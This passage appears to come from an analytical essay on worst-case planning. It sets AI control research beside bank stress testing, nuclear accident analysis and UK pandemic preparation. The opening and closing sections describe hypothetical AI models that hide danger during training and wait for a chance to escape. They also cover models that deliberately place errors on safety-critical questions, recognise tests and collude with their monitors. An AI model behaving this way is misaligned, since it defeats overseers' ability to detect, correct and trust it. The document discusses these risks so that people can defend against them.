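A developer has to worry both that training will produce a dangerous model and that such a model will look for a way past the developer's controls. Only the model is an opponent, and Shlegeris argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that this difference affects how much partial progress achieves. If 10% of the models that training might produce are dangerous and a new method removes nine-tenths of those, the chance of getting a dangerous one falls to about 1%.

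Partial progress may achieve much less once a developer has a dangerous model. Suppose there are 100 ways past the developer's controls and it blocks 90. A model that stumbled on them at random would get through a tenth as often, but one that searched well could use any of the ten that remained. Shlegeris therefore thinks developers facing such a model need controls they can strongly argue are infallible. This is the right standard for a model that can find every gap, but a weaker model might miss them all or reveal itself while looking.

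Developers can use frequencies to estimate how likely training is to produce a dangerous model, then assume the worst case for how that model would behave. If training has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous model, and that model would certainly find a gap, the overall risk is 1%. Treating the model's behaviour as an accident with a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting a gap would give 0.001%, which is a thousand times too low.

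This separation is less clear when developers train a model until it passes their safety tests. The training still isn't meant to produce a dangerous model, but it rewards any model that passes, which could include a dangerous one that has learned to hide the danger.

A model may also have a good record because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits for a day when the chance of success is high enough, so days without an attack reveal little about how vulnerable the target is. Shlegeris similarly thinks a highly capable dangerous model would probably wait until its developer connected it to the internet, rather than try to escape during training.

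### Errors that a model can choose

Even a very low error rate can be dangerous if a model controls when it makes errors. UK AISI hopes to prove that certain training methods produce systems that are right in all but a small share of cases. The standard theory treats the remaining errors as random, but the team warns that an advanced model might choose when to make them. The debate safety case also has to allow for this.

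Suppose a model answers 5,000 questions, 25 of which are critical to safety, and gets ten (0.2%) wrong. If the errors are random, there is about a 5% chance that any of the critical answers is wrong. If the model can choose which questions to get wrong, it can put all ten errors among the critical answers. A test that measured only the error rate would give the model the same score in both cases.

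UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs, so that no single answer decides anything important. This works against scattered errors, but a model that gave the same false answer every time would defeat it. The team also wants a method that makes a model choose randomly among acceptable solutions to a task, so that it can't pick the one that best serves a hidden aim.

The people who check the model make errors too, and a model might learn which questions they tend to get wrong. UK AISI proposes assuming that human judges are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions. The training procedure would check whether errors on a carefully chosen set of questions of that size could reverse the final answer. If they could, it would report that the answer is uncertain.

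Developers can also direct their checks to where an error would do most harm, as the airport police did with their patrols. If staff check 100 of the 5,000 answers at random, each critical answer has only a 2% chance of being checked. If they know which 25 are critical, they can check all of those and choose the other 75 at random, so that the model can't predict which answers will go unchecked.

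## How bank stress tests keep severe scenarios plausible

Planners who prepare for the worst scenario on a list need a plausibility limit, because adding one absurd scenario can change their decision. Bank supervisors face this problem whenever they run a stress test, a trial of a plan, institution or system against a deliberately severe scenario. If they imagine too mild a recession, they will miss banks that are in danger, but if they imagine the collapse of the whole economy, every bank will fail and they won't learn which ones most need more capital.

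### From a recession to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, begins its annual test by describing an imaginary recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables over about two years. Its models then estimate how much each large bank would lose on loans and trading, and how much it would still earn. The difference raises or lowers the bank's capital, which is roughly the owners' money available to absorb losses. Supervisors express capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily.

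In the Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test, the large banks' combined common equity capital ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, far above the 4.5% minimum. The fall was the smallest since the Fed reformed the test in 2020, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. The ratio alone doesn't show whether banks have become safer or the test has become easier.

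The fall in a bank's capital ratio during the test normally determines an extra requirement called the stress capital buffer. The Fed adds a year of planned dividends to the fall and sets the buffer at the total or 2.5%, whichever is higher. If a bank's ratio fell from 12% to 8% and its planned dividends came to 0.5%, its buffer would be 4.5%. The bank would then need a ratio of at least 9%, which is the 4.5% minimum plus the buffer. A bank that dips into its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses, so banks care a great deal about which recession the Fed chooses.

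### The worst loss within a set distance

To judge whether a scenario is severe enough, the ECB, the euro area's central bank, compares it with the worst values in the historical record and with the range of outcomes that economic models project. By these measures, the severity of scenarios in EU-wide tests rose until 2023 and then levelled off. But a scenario can be severe by historical standards and still miss the combination of events that would hurt a particular bank most.

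*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) proposes setting a plausibility limit, then searching all the scenarios within it for the one with the largest loss. Unlike scenario discovery, this search returns only that scenario.

They measure plausibility by the Mahalanobis distance, which shows how far a scenario lies from normal conditions:

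distance = √[(r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)]

Here, r lists the changes in the scenario, μ lists the changes expected in normal conditions, and Σ records how much each factor varies and how closely the factors move together. In the slides *Macro Stress and Worst Case Analysis*, the same researchers interpret the distance as the size of a move in standard deviations, extended to several factors at once.

Suppose a bank loses 3 million for each percentage point that one market falls and 1 million for each point that a second market falls. The markets move independently, with expected changes of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 2 points. If they fall by a and b points, the formula reduces to √[a² + (b/2)²].

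A fall of one standard deviation costs the bank 3 million in the first market and 2 million in the second. In the worst scenario, the two falls, measured in standard deviations, are in the same ratio, 3 to 2. At a distance of 3, the first market falls by 2.5 standard deviations (2.5 points) and the second by 1.66 (3.3 points). The bank loses 3 × √(3² + 2²), or 10.8 million.

A supervisor who stressed one market at a time would find a smaller loss. At the same distance, a fall in the first market alone costs 9 million, and a fall in the second alone costs 6 million. These losses add up to 15 million, but a scenario that combines both falls has a distance of 4.2, well outside the limit.

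The worst scenario moves when the bank changes its exposures.

| Loss per point in each market (millions) | Worst falls at distance 3 (points) | Loss in that scenario (millions) | Loss if the falls are 2.5 and 3.3 points (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.3 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 and 5.9 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| 0 and 3.25 | 0 and 6 | 19.5 | 10.8 |

A supervisor who kept using the original scenario would see no difference between the first and third banks, although the third could lose almost twice as much in another scenario at the same distance.

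Breuer and colleagues also show that when a scenario specifies only some of the factors, giving the others their expected values, based on the specified ones, makes the scenario as plausible as possible. Suppose the two markets had a correlation of 0.5 and the supervisor specified only a three-point fall in the first. The expected fall in the second would then also be three points, and the bank would lose 12 million. If the supervisor left the second market unchanged, the bank would lose only 9 million, and the scenario would be less plausible, at a distance of 3.5 instead of 3.

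### How unlikely is a distance of three?

*A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) shows how to convert distances into probabilities. Its simplest case uses factors that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. With two such factors, about 1.1% of outcomes lie beyond a distance of 3. The bank's chance of losing more than 10.8 million is smaller, about one in 740, because most outcomes beyond that distance involve rising markets or less damaging falls.

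The probability of an outcome beyond a given distance depends on the number of factors. With ten, more than half of all outcomes lie beyond a distance of 3. If a supervisor instead fixed the probability and searched the region that contains 99% of outcomes, the region's radius would be 3.0 with two factors and 4.8 with ten. Adding eight markets in which the bank had no money would then raise the bank's worst loss from 10.9 to 17.4 million. Breuer and colleagues fix the distance, so adding such markets doesn't change the worst loss, but readers need to know the number of factors to tell how rare a distance of 3 is.

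The shape of the distribution matters even more. If two factors are normally distributed, the probability of a scenario at a distance of 5 or more is about one in 270,000. If they instead follow Student's t distribution, which produces extreme values more often, with four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviations, the probability is about one in 180. Years of ordinary data may fit both curves fairly well, so a supervisor who picked the wrong one could dismiss a scenario that was more than a thousand times as likely as it seemed.

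Factors can also behave differently in a crisis. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) warns that a model can match each factor's past behaviour and the correlations between factors, yet generate the wrong kind of extreme scenario. For example, two markets that usually move separately might crash together when the same investors have to sell in both. A supervisor who used only the ordinary correlation would greatly underestimate the chance of a joint crash. The paper's method is meant to learn the structure of extreme events from data and extend it beyond the worst ones on record.

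### Starting from the bank's failure

A reverse stress test starts from a bank's failure and works backward to what would cause it. Suppose the bank in the example fails if it loses 15 million. The most plausible scenario that causes such a loss combines falls of 3.5 and 4.6 points and lies at a distance of 4.2. The supervisor doesn't need to choose a plausibility limit before the search, because the search finds the distance to failure. The bank's managers still have to decide whether a failure at that distance deserves a response.

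This calculation reverses the earlier one by fixing the loss and minimizing the distance. *Analytical scores for stress scenarios* (2020) recommends a version of it for clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. According to the paper, searching for the largest loss is appropriate for a portfolio manager but poorly suited to a clearing house's stress tests.

A single scenario can give managers false confidence about how the bank would fail. Falls of 3 and 6 points in the two markets also cost the bank 15 million, as do falls of 4 and 3 points, and both scenarios are nearly as plausible as the most plausible one. Managers who prepared only for the most plausible scenario might protect the bank against the first market and overlook a larger fall in the second. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) therefore adds two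 sets of scenarios. One contains small variations on the most plausible scenario, and the other contains every scenario that uses up the bank's capital and is almost as plausible. The second set is more useful for finding other ways the bank could fail.

### Scenarios that reveal hidden exposures

Supervisors can find a bank's worst scenario only if they know its exposures, which the bank usually knows better than they do. *Designing Stress Scenarios* (Parlatore and Philippon, 2022) describes a supervisor who asks banks to estimate their losses under each scenario, works out their exposures from the answers, and then decides what the banks must change.

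The most damaging scenario can fail to show how banks differ. If the supervisor asks about falls of 2.5 and 3.3 points, the first and third banks in the table both report losses of 10.8 million. A milder scenario, with a two-point fall in the first market alone, does distinguish them, because the first bank loses 6 million and the third loses nothing.

Banks' estimates contain errors, so Parlatore and Philippon use a Kalman filter, a method that updates an estimate by weighting each new measurement according to its reliability. Suppose the supervisor thinks the first bank loses 2 million per point in the first market, with a standard error of 1 million. The bank then reports a loss of 6 million for the two-point fall, with a standard error of 2 million. Dividing by two gives a loss of 3 million per point, with a standard error of 1 million. The two estimates are equally reliable, so the filter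 averages them to get 2.5 million.

A harsher scenario can reveal more about a bank's exposure. If the bank reported 12 million for a four-point fall, with the same 2 million error, the implied exposure would be accurate to within 0.5 million per point, and the filter would move the estimate to 2.8 million. But a bank has less experience of large falls, so its error may grow with the severity of the scenario. If the error doubled to 4 million, the harsher scenario would be no more informative than the milder one.

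The best scenario also depends on what the supervisor can do with the test results. Parlatore and Philippon find that a supervisor who uses capital requirements should set them to cover losses in an adverse scenario. When the supervisor can order a bank to reduce a particular exposure, the intervention depends on where there is both uncertainty about exposures and real economic risk. Learning the exact size of an exposure has little value if the market concerned hardly ever moves.

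### A test that missed a housing crash

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee American home loans. Before the 2008 financial crisis, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a stress test to set how much capital they had to hold. The test did not prepare them for the fall in house prices, and the government took control of both companies in September 2008.

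Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, describe OFHEO's stress test as a "spectacular failure" and as the only earlier U.S. attempt to tie capital requirements to stress test results. They examined its predictions for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. The main problems they found were that OFHEO never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, and that its house price scenario was too mild.

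Errors in the model and the scenario could compound each other. If an outdated model predicts half as many defaults as it should, and a mild scenario halves the predicted loss on each default, the total predicted loss is a quarter of the right figure. A harsher house-price scenario would correct only part of the shortfall. Supervisors therefore have to check the model that turns a scenario into losses as carefully as the scenario itself.

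OFHEO had also published the full details of its test. In *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, an earlier, 2013 version of the study, Frame and colleagues present the case as a lesson for the Federal Reserve. The case shows that letting outsiders inspect a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. But the two problems they identified were the regulator's own choices, and those problems don't establish that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac exploited the published model.

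### The dispute over publishing the Fed's test

The Fed announced in December 2024 that it would change its own stress test, and banking groups sued it that month for more transparency and a larger say in the rules. In October 2025 it proposed to publish its models and invite comments each year on its scenarios and on important changes to the models. It also proposed guides for how additional economic variables should move in a scenario.

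Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the changes. She complained that the programme had long suffered from "limited transparency, unreasonable year-over-year volatility", and the lack of a meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). A bank can't plan its lending well if its capital requirement jumps for reasons it can't examine. Outsiders who see the models may also find mistakes that the Fed's staff missed.

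Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor in the post, voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimated, and make their balance sheets look safer around the time of the test. The third bank in the table shows how this could work. It has sold everything in the first market and bought more in the second. Its loss in the known scenario is still 10.8 million, but its worst loss has risen from 10.8 to 19.5 million.

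If many banks made the same move, they would all suffer when the second market fell. Barr also expected banks to put less work into their own risk models, creating a "model monoculture" in which nobody notices what the Fed's models leave out. He further objected that banks would challenge every assumption that raised their requirements and ignore those that lowered them, so each round of comments would tend to weaken the test.

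In 2017, Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, dismissed the worry that banks would game the tests. Money and Banking's *Ensuring Stress Tests Remain Effective* quotes his prediction that banks that are told the rules "will comply with the rules". Bank examiners might well notice a bank that sold all its holdings in one market, but they would find it harder to spot small shifts by many banks.

Both sides argue mainly from incentives. According to Barr, the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate the effect on capital. The OFHEO case supports his separate fear that a public process would make models slow to change, although publishing a model does not force a regulator to leave it unchanged for years.

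In February, the Fed adopted its 2026 scenarios largely as proposed. It kept banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on the models. Barr (2026) dissented, objecting that the buffers would reflect outdated information about banks' risks and that several changes to the models had made the test milder.

Barr had earlier calculated that three of the proposed models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected changes to its model of banks' income to offset most of this increase. He doubted that the offset would last, partly because the income model would use the industry's own estimates, which banks would have a reason to make optimistic. The same incentive would weaken Parlatore and Philippon's method if banks could slant their answers without being caught.

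The Fed approved the final rules by six votes to one on September 30, 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. From 2028, it will average each bank's two latest results when setting its buffer. The Fed expects the reforms to cut the volatility of requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging alone could achieve this cut if results in different years were independent. The drawback is that buffers would adjust more slowly. If a bank's projected fall in capital rose from three to five percentage points, its buffer would at first reflect only half of the increase.

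Bao Yilong, reporting on the vote for Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, writes that banks with large trading businesses will also face two market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. This makes the test harder to game. For example, a second scenario with a six-point fall in the second market would expose the third bank in the table. In *Designing Market Shock Scenarios*, Abdymomunov, Duan and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that a single scenario can miss vulnerabilities, and they propose a way to capture most of the risk with a few scenarios.

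The Fed could go further and publish the search method without fixing the scenario. A bank that changed its exposures would then change its own worst scenario, and could gain only by exploiting errors in the estimated distances or losses. But each bank would face a different recession, which would make the results harder to compare and might seem unfair to the banks.

Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements. He wants supervisors to use it more flexibly, to find vulnerabilities, challenge banks' assumptions and press for corrections. Banks would then gain less from gaming a particular scenario, but they would also no longer face an automatic penalty for doing badly, so more would depend on whether supervisors were willing to act.

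### What an AI developer could copy

An AI developer could run a reverse stress test on its monitoring. In the earlier example, staff fall behind if false alarms rise from the normal 1,000 a day to more than 2,500. If the number of actions and the rate of false alarms are independent and equally variable in percentage terms, the most plausible way to reach that point is for both to rise by about 58%. The developer can check its daily records to see how often either has risen that much, and whether they tend to rise together.

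The company could then copy the capital buffer by deciding in advance how much spare capacity to keep. For instance, if a severe but plausible day would produce 2,200 alarms, the company could require enough staff to check that many and delay new deployments whenever it had too few. Setting the rule before running the test would make it harder to declare an inconvenient scenario implausible afterwards.

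Developers can also choose tests by how much they would learn from them. A model that passes a difficult test might be safe, or it might have behaved well only because it recognised the test. As with the two banks that reported the same loss, a milder test could be more informative than a harsher one if only the milder test would give different results under the two explanations. Developers should update their tests as models change and keep some private, because a team that knows every scenario can train a model to pass without fixing the underlying problem.

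The distance method itself is much harder for AI developers to copy. Banks can estimate Σ from long records of market prices and loan defaults, but AI developers have no comparable record of models escaping control or sabotaging research. If they guess Σ, the result can depend heavily on the guess. In the banking example, raising the second market's standard deviation from 2 to 4 points changes the worst scenario from falls of 2.5 and 3.3 points to falls of 1.8 and 9.6 points, and raises the loss from 10.8 million to 15 million.

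Developers also don't know how much harm each increase in a model's capabilities would cause. A bank can calculate from its accounts roughly what a fall in house prices would cost it, but nobody can do the same for a model becoming somewhat better at deception. The harm may stay close to zero until the model can evade every safeguard and then rise abruptly, so even with accurate measurements of past models, developers might not know how close they were to danger.

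Without these data, a developer can still list several routes to a failure and ask specialists which would require the least unusual conditions. The specialists can rank the routes without assigning each a distance or a probability, and they can explain why they disagree. But the ranking can't show whether the most plausible route has a one-in-ten chance of happening or a one-in-a-million chance. The developer can use sets of probabilities if specialists can give rough ranges. Without such ranges, calling a scenario "three standard deviations" from normal would present a guess as a measurement.

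## How preparing for severe scenarios can crowd out likelier ones

Planners who can't measure how plausible a scenario is may choose the most frightening one. Critics of planning for the worst say this happens often and takes money and attention away from likelier problems. The loss in safety can be large. If scenario C in the A, B, C example had a probability of 1% instead of 5%, funding its project would lower the overall chance of failure by only 0.2 percentage points, while funding B's project would lower it by 1.25 points.

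### When probability stops mattering

People who feel strongly about an outcome tend to focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this habit in *Probability Neglect* (2002).

The clearest evidence he cites is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked some people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical study in which they might receive a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and asked others the same about a study in which they might lose $20. The median payment to avoid the $20 loss was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10, although someone who would pay $10 to avoid a nearly certain shock should pay only about ten cents to avoid a 1% chance of one.

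Sunstein ran a similar experiment with 83 law students, asking how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain question and others read a gruesome description of the cancer. Students who read the plain version would pay an average of $71 to eliminate a risk of one in a million and $194 for a risk ten times as high, an increase of 173%. Those who read the gruesome version would pay $133 and $241, an increase of 81%. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and each group had only about 20 students.

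The theory behind the shock experiment is also in some doubt. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, records one attempt to replicate Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper. In 2018, Klein and colleagues tested another of its claims, that emotionally appealing rewards become more attractive when people are unsure of getting them, and found a very small effect in the opposite direction. They did not repeat the shock experiment.

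Sunstein also cites evidence that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities, whether or not they feel strongly about the risk. In one study, people were willing to pay about the same insurance premium, on average, for a risk of one in 100,000 as for one in 10 million. This insensitivity can also make people ignore a risk. When researchers told people that their chance of dying in an accident was one in 4 million per car trip, 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. One person can reasonably ignore a one in 500,000 risk of death, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 of them will die. Probability neglect can therefore lead governments to do too little about a severe risk as well as too much.

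Vivid scenarios can also change people's estimates. In RAND's water study, some participants came to think that bad outcomes were more likely. Probability neglect is a different mistake, in which planners may have a good estimate but fail to use it. Sunstein's criticism doesn't apply where no estimate is available. He allows in a footnote that people who can't assign probabilities "might do well to focus on the worst case".

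### How a worst case grows

In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) describes a conference panel whose moderator asked for nightmare scenarios. The panellists described large attacks on communications, the power grid and the financial system, combined with a physical attack. Schneier's own nightmare was that people would keep talking about their nightmare scenarios.

Someone can always make a worst case worse by adding another disaster. Suppose a cyberattack on a power grid would do $1 billion of damage, $2 billion if it came during a severe cold spell, and $4 billion if hospital generators failed as well. If each addition has a one-in-ten chance, the final version does four times as much damage as the first but is only a hundredth as likely, so it contributes a twenty-fifth as much to expected loss. Planners who looked only at the damage would still choose the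 final version, and an official who wanted a larger budget would have a reason to keep adding disasters.

In most decisions, each option also has its own worst case. Schneier points out that a nuclear power plant could melt down, but that without it a country might run short of power and fall into anarchy. When ash from an Icelandic volcano threatened aircraft in 2010, flying risked a crash, and grounding planes risked the lives of people waiting for organ transplants. Someone who mentions the worst case for only one option can use it to justify almost anything. Maximin avoids this particular error because it compares the worst outcomes of all the options, including doing nothing.

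Risk Management Magazine's *Nightmare Scenario* (2012) gives an extreme example of ignoring probability. In November 2001, US Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. A 1% chance of a nuclear attack could justify a very large response because the damage would be so great. But treating that chance as a certainty overstates the expected loss a hundredfold and gives a government no way to choose between a threat with a 1% chance and one with a 50% chance.

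Schneier makes the same objection to how officials look for threats. In *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* (2009), he writes that the US Department of Homeland Security hired science fiction writers to spend a day thinking of ways terrorists could attack. He blames the success of the September 11, 2001 attacks on poor coordination within the FBI and some luck for the attackers, and doubts that officials' lack of imagination was the cause. He thinks more imagination mainly produces more "movie-plot threats" and more fear.

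A reader of *Worst-Case Thinking* gave a counter-example from the Gulf of Mexico, where an oil rig had exploded three weeks earlier and oil was still spilling into the sea. The reader wrote that the oil industry had dismissed such a disaster as unthinkable when it was perhaps inevitable. Imagining scenarios is useful for listing them, but not for deciding which ones deserve the money.

### Risks that stay on the list

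Some severe risks remain priorities because nobody can learn enough to rule them out. Ben Garfinkel (2022) argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that this makes people worry most about the risks they understand least, even if they reason well.

Suppose planners hear about ten possible catastrophes and give each a 10% chance of being a major threat. They can study five of them thoroughly, as scientists have studied climate change with tested models and records of past temperatures. The other five are too hard to study, so their estimates stay at 10%. There is a 59% chance that none of the five they study will turn out to be a major threat. If so, the planners can stop worrying about those five, and the five they couldn't study will fill the top of their list, even though all ten had the same estimate at the start.

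Garfinkel thinks AI systems with harmful aims may be a risk of this kind, since the case for worrying about them relies on ambiguous concepts, rough analogies and present-day systems that may differ greatly from later ones. He doesn't conclude that people should worry less. The planners in the example have good reason to focus on the five risks they couldn't rule out, even though better-informed people will probably look back and think they worried too much.

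One reader objected that 10% was too high a starting probability. The reader expected that learning more would lower about 99% of such fears to a 1% chance and confirm the rest, which implies a starting probability of about 2%. Garfinkel replied that he meant 10% only for the few most plausible risks, and that even 1% would be too high for most proposed catastrophes. The starting probability matters a lot for risks that are hard to study, because later evidence won't move the estimate far.

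Garfinkel's argument gives more reason to worry than to spend. Weak evidence doesn't make a risk large, and planners who know little about a risk often know little about how to reduce it, so the marginal value of their work may be low. In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he was uneasy about encouraging people already doing other good work to switch to AI before someone had analysed the arguments much more thoroughly.

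### Large pipe breaks and Three Mile Island

Planners sometimes prepare for one severe scenario and assume that a system that can survive it can survive all the milder ones. American nuclear regulators did this in the 1960s and 1970s, when they required reactors to withstand a set of "design-basis accidents", above all a sudden break in one of the large pipes that carry cooling water to the reactor.

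The manufacturer General Electric warned in the 1960s that this approach overlooked small mishaps that could lead to a serious accident, according to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The company had an interest in the matter because it wanted the regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, to relax its requirements for containment buildings in exchange for more reliable emergency cooling. The commission refused.

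In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, to estimate the risk of a major accident. His team drew fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures of parts such as valves, pumps and power supplies can combine to cause an accident. They then calculated a probability for each combination. The *Reactor Safety Study* came out in 1975, the year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over as regulator. According to the NRC's history of the project, it showed that small losses of coolant mattered much more than people had thought, and that large losses mattered less. It also found that accidents were more likely than experts had expected, but that most would do less harm.

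The study's reputation was badly damaged because its summary presented the probabilities with far more confidence than the data allowed. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but criticised some "indefensible" calculations and the summary's "soothing tones", according to the NRC's short account, *The Reactor Safety Study*. The group also thought the regulations rested on too little research into small coolant losses and human error. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

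The accident happened two months later, on March 28, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pumps failed, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through it, but the operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically. Part of the reactor core melted.

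President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. In its October 1979 report, *The Need for Change*, the Kemeny Commission found that regulators and the industry had become preoccupied with large pipe breaks, assuming that if they could control those, they didn't need to worry about analysing smaller accidents. But a large break develops so fast that machines have to respond, while a small leak develops slowly and leaves much more to the operators. The commission found serious faults in the operators' training and the control room design. It recommended studying combinations of minor failures more thoroughly, because they happen much more often than huge accidents.

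In *Supplemental View*, a statement attached to the commission's report, Thomas Pigford added that experts had analysed and predicted this type of accident. The regulators therefore had a warning from a study whose overall risk estimates they had just disowned.

The planners' mistake was to prepare for only one kind of accident and to choose it for its dramatic start. A small leak could also melt the core, and the plant was poorly prepared for such a leak. A search for the plant's vulnerabilities should therefore have identified small leaks, even if nobody had known how often they occurred. Planning for a severe accident still did some good at Three Mile Island, where the containment building helped prevent a significant dose of radiation to the public.

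Planning by probability alone would have been risky too, because the estimates were poor. General Electric once calculated that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine fault was less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Fault trees were more useful for finding and comparing routes to an accident than for calculating how safe a reactor was overall.

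### Britain's plan for an influenza pandemic

Britain's pandemic planning before COVID-19 also depended heavily on one scenario. For each major risk, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they considered plausible after leaving out highly unlikely ones. In the 2017 *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, the scenario for pandemic influenza was that up to half the population would fall ill and up to 750,000 people would die. New infectious diseases were listed separately, with a scenario of several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths. COVID-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

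The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), in its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had relied too much on the influenza scenario and on their judgment that influenza was the most likely threat. They had planned mainly to cope with a disease's effects rather than prevent its spread. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading, so the government gave little thought to mass testing or lockdowns. It virtually abandoned the strategy when COVID-19 arrived.

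The influenza plan failed because it covered only one type of pandemic, and COVID-19 required measures that the plan had ruled out or neglected. The failure did not come from choosing a scenario that was too severe or too unlikely. The scenario had more deaths than COVID-19 caused, and officials who chose scenarios purely by probability would also have picked influenza. A more severe scenario for new diseases would have helped, because officials planning for 100 deaths had little reason to prepare to trace contacts nationally.

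A second scenario helps only if people act on it. In February 2016, UK health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, in an exercise called Alice. It raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing that became very important in the COVID-19 pandemic four years later, but the government's main pandemic plan was still for influenza.

*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a report by a House of Lords committee on risk planning, was published during the pandemic, in December 2021. It urged the government to depend less on forecasting separate risks and to build general resilience, meaning capacities that help in many kinds of emergency. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later recommended moving away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios towards a wider range, and considering how to prevent an emergency as well as how to deal with its consequences.

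By then, the government's 2023 *National Risk Register* had replaced the influenza scenario with a pandemic caused by an unspecified respiratory disease, with up to 840,000 deaths. This removed the assumption that the next pandemic would be influenza, but the main scenario was still a single severe one. Two diseases that killed equal numbers of people could require very different plans if one spread mostly before people had symptoms and the other only afterwards.

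### The dispute over speculative AI risks

Critics of AI safety policy make a similar complaint about scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether it is above zero, and they put catastrophic misalignment in this category. They object to drastic policies based on such risks, particularly limits on who may develop or obtain powerful models, because they think these policies would concentrate power in a few companies and make society less able to cope with AI's other dangers. They prefer policies that increase resilience, which should help whether or not the speculative risks are real.

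Defenders answer that uncertainty about a catastrophe is a reason for care. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should allow at least a 1% chance that artificial superintelligence will arrive within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive long afterward. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety*, which makes the same argument, thought 1% was too high because the prior probability for any single decade was very small.

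That objection has become harder to defend since the AI Futures Project's forecasts moved to 2027. But even a high probability of very capable AI isn't enough to determine which policies are worthwhile. Suppose a restriction on powerful models would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a tenth, but would add 0.2 percentage points to the chance that a small group of people seizes power. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the restriction does more good than harm only if the risk of takeover is above 2%. People who disagree about the restriction could then check whether they disagree about the risk of takeover, how much the restriction would reduce it, or how much it would raise the chance that a small group seizes power.

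Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is also concerned that a defence against one scenario can make another worse. Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, considers several ways that AI could turn out very badly, including catastrophic misuse, loss of control to AI systems and the concentration of power in a few people's hands. Keeping advanced models away from the public may reduce misuse, but it also gives more power to whoever still has them. Barak wants safety restrictions to be "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks" and opposes broad ones based on hypothetical risks. (Such restrictions would affect OpenAI's business, though Barak says the opinions are his own.)

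Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be through a "hot mess" of many smaller problems rather than a single cause. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and companies short of computing power reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that does serious but not catastrophic damage. The US government panics and restricts new models to AI companies' own research and to national security. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. The US restriction was meant to prevent a catastrophe but helps cause one, and none of the early events would rank high on a list of worst cases.

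This exact sequence is very unlikely, as is any detailed story about the future, and Barak offers it only as an illustration. But it shows why planners should test policies against combinations of moderate problems. They could use scenario discovery to find such combinations if someone built a good enough model.

Barak's preference for measurable risks would leave out the risks Garfinkel describes, which stay uncertain because nobody can study them well. Barak thinks that current models' failures are usually related to the task they were given, and that the models don't secretly pursue long-term goals. If so, developers can have AI systems monitor one another with little fear of collusion. But he accepts that this could change as models become more capable, and that testing for scheming will become harder. A rule that waited for clear measurements might therefore fail when developers most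 needed it.

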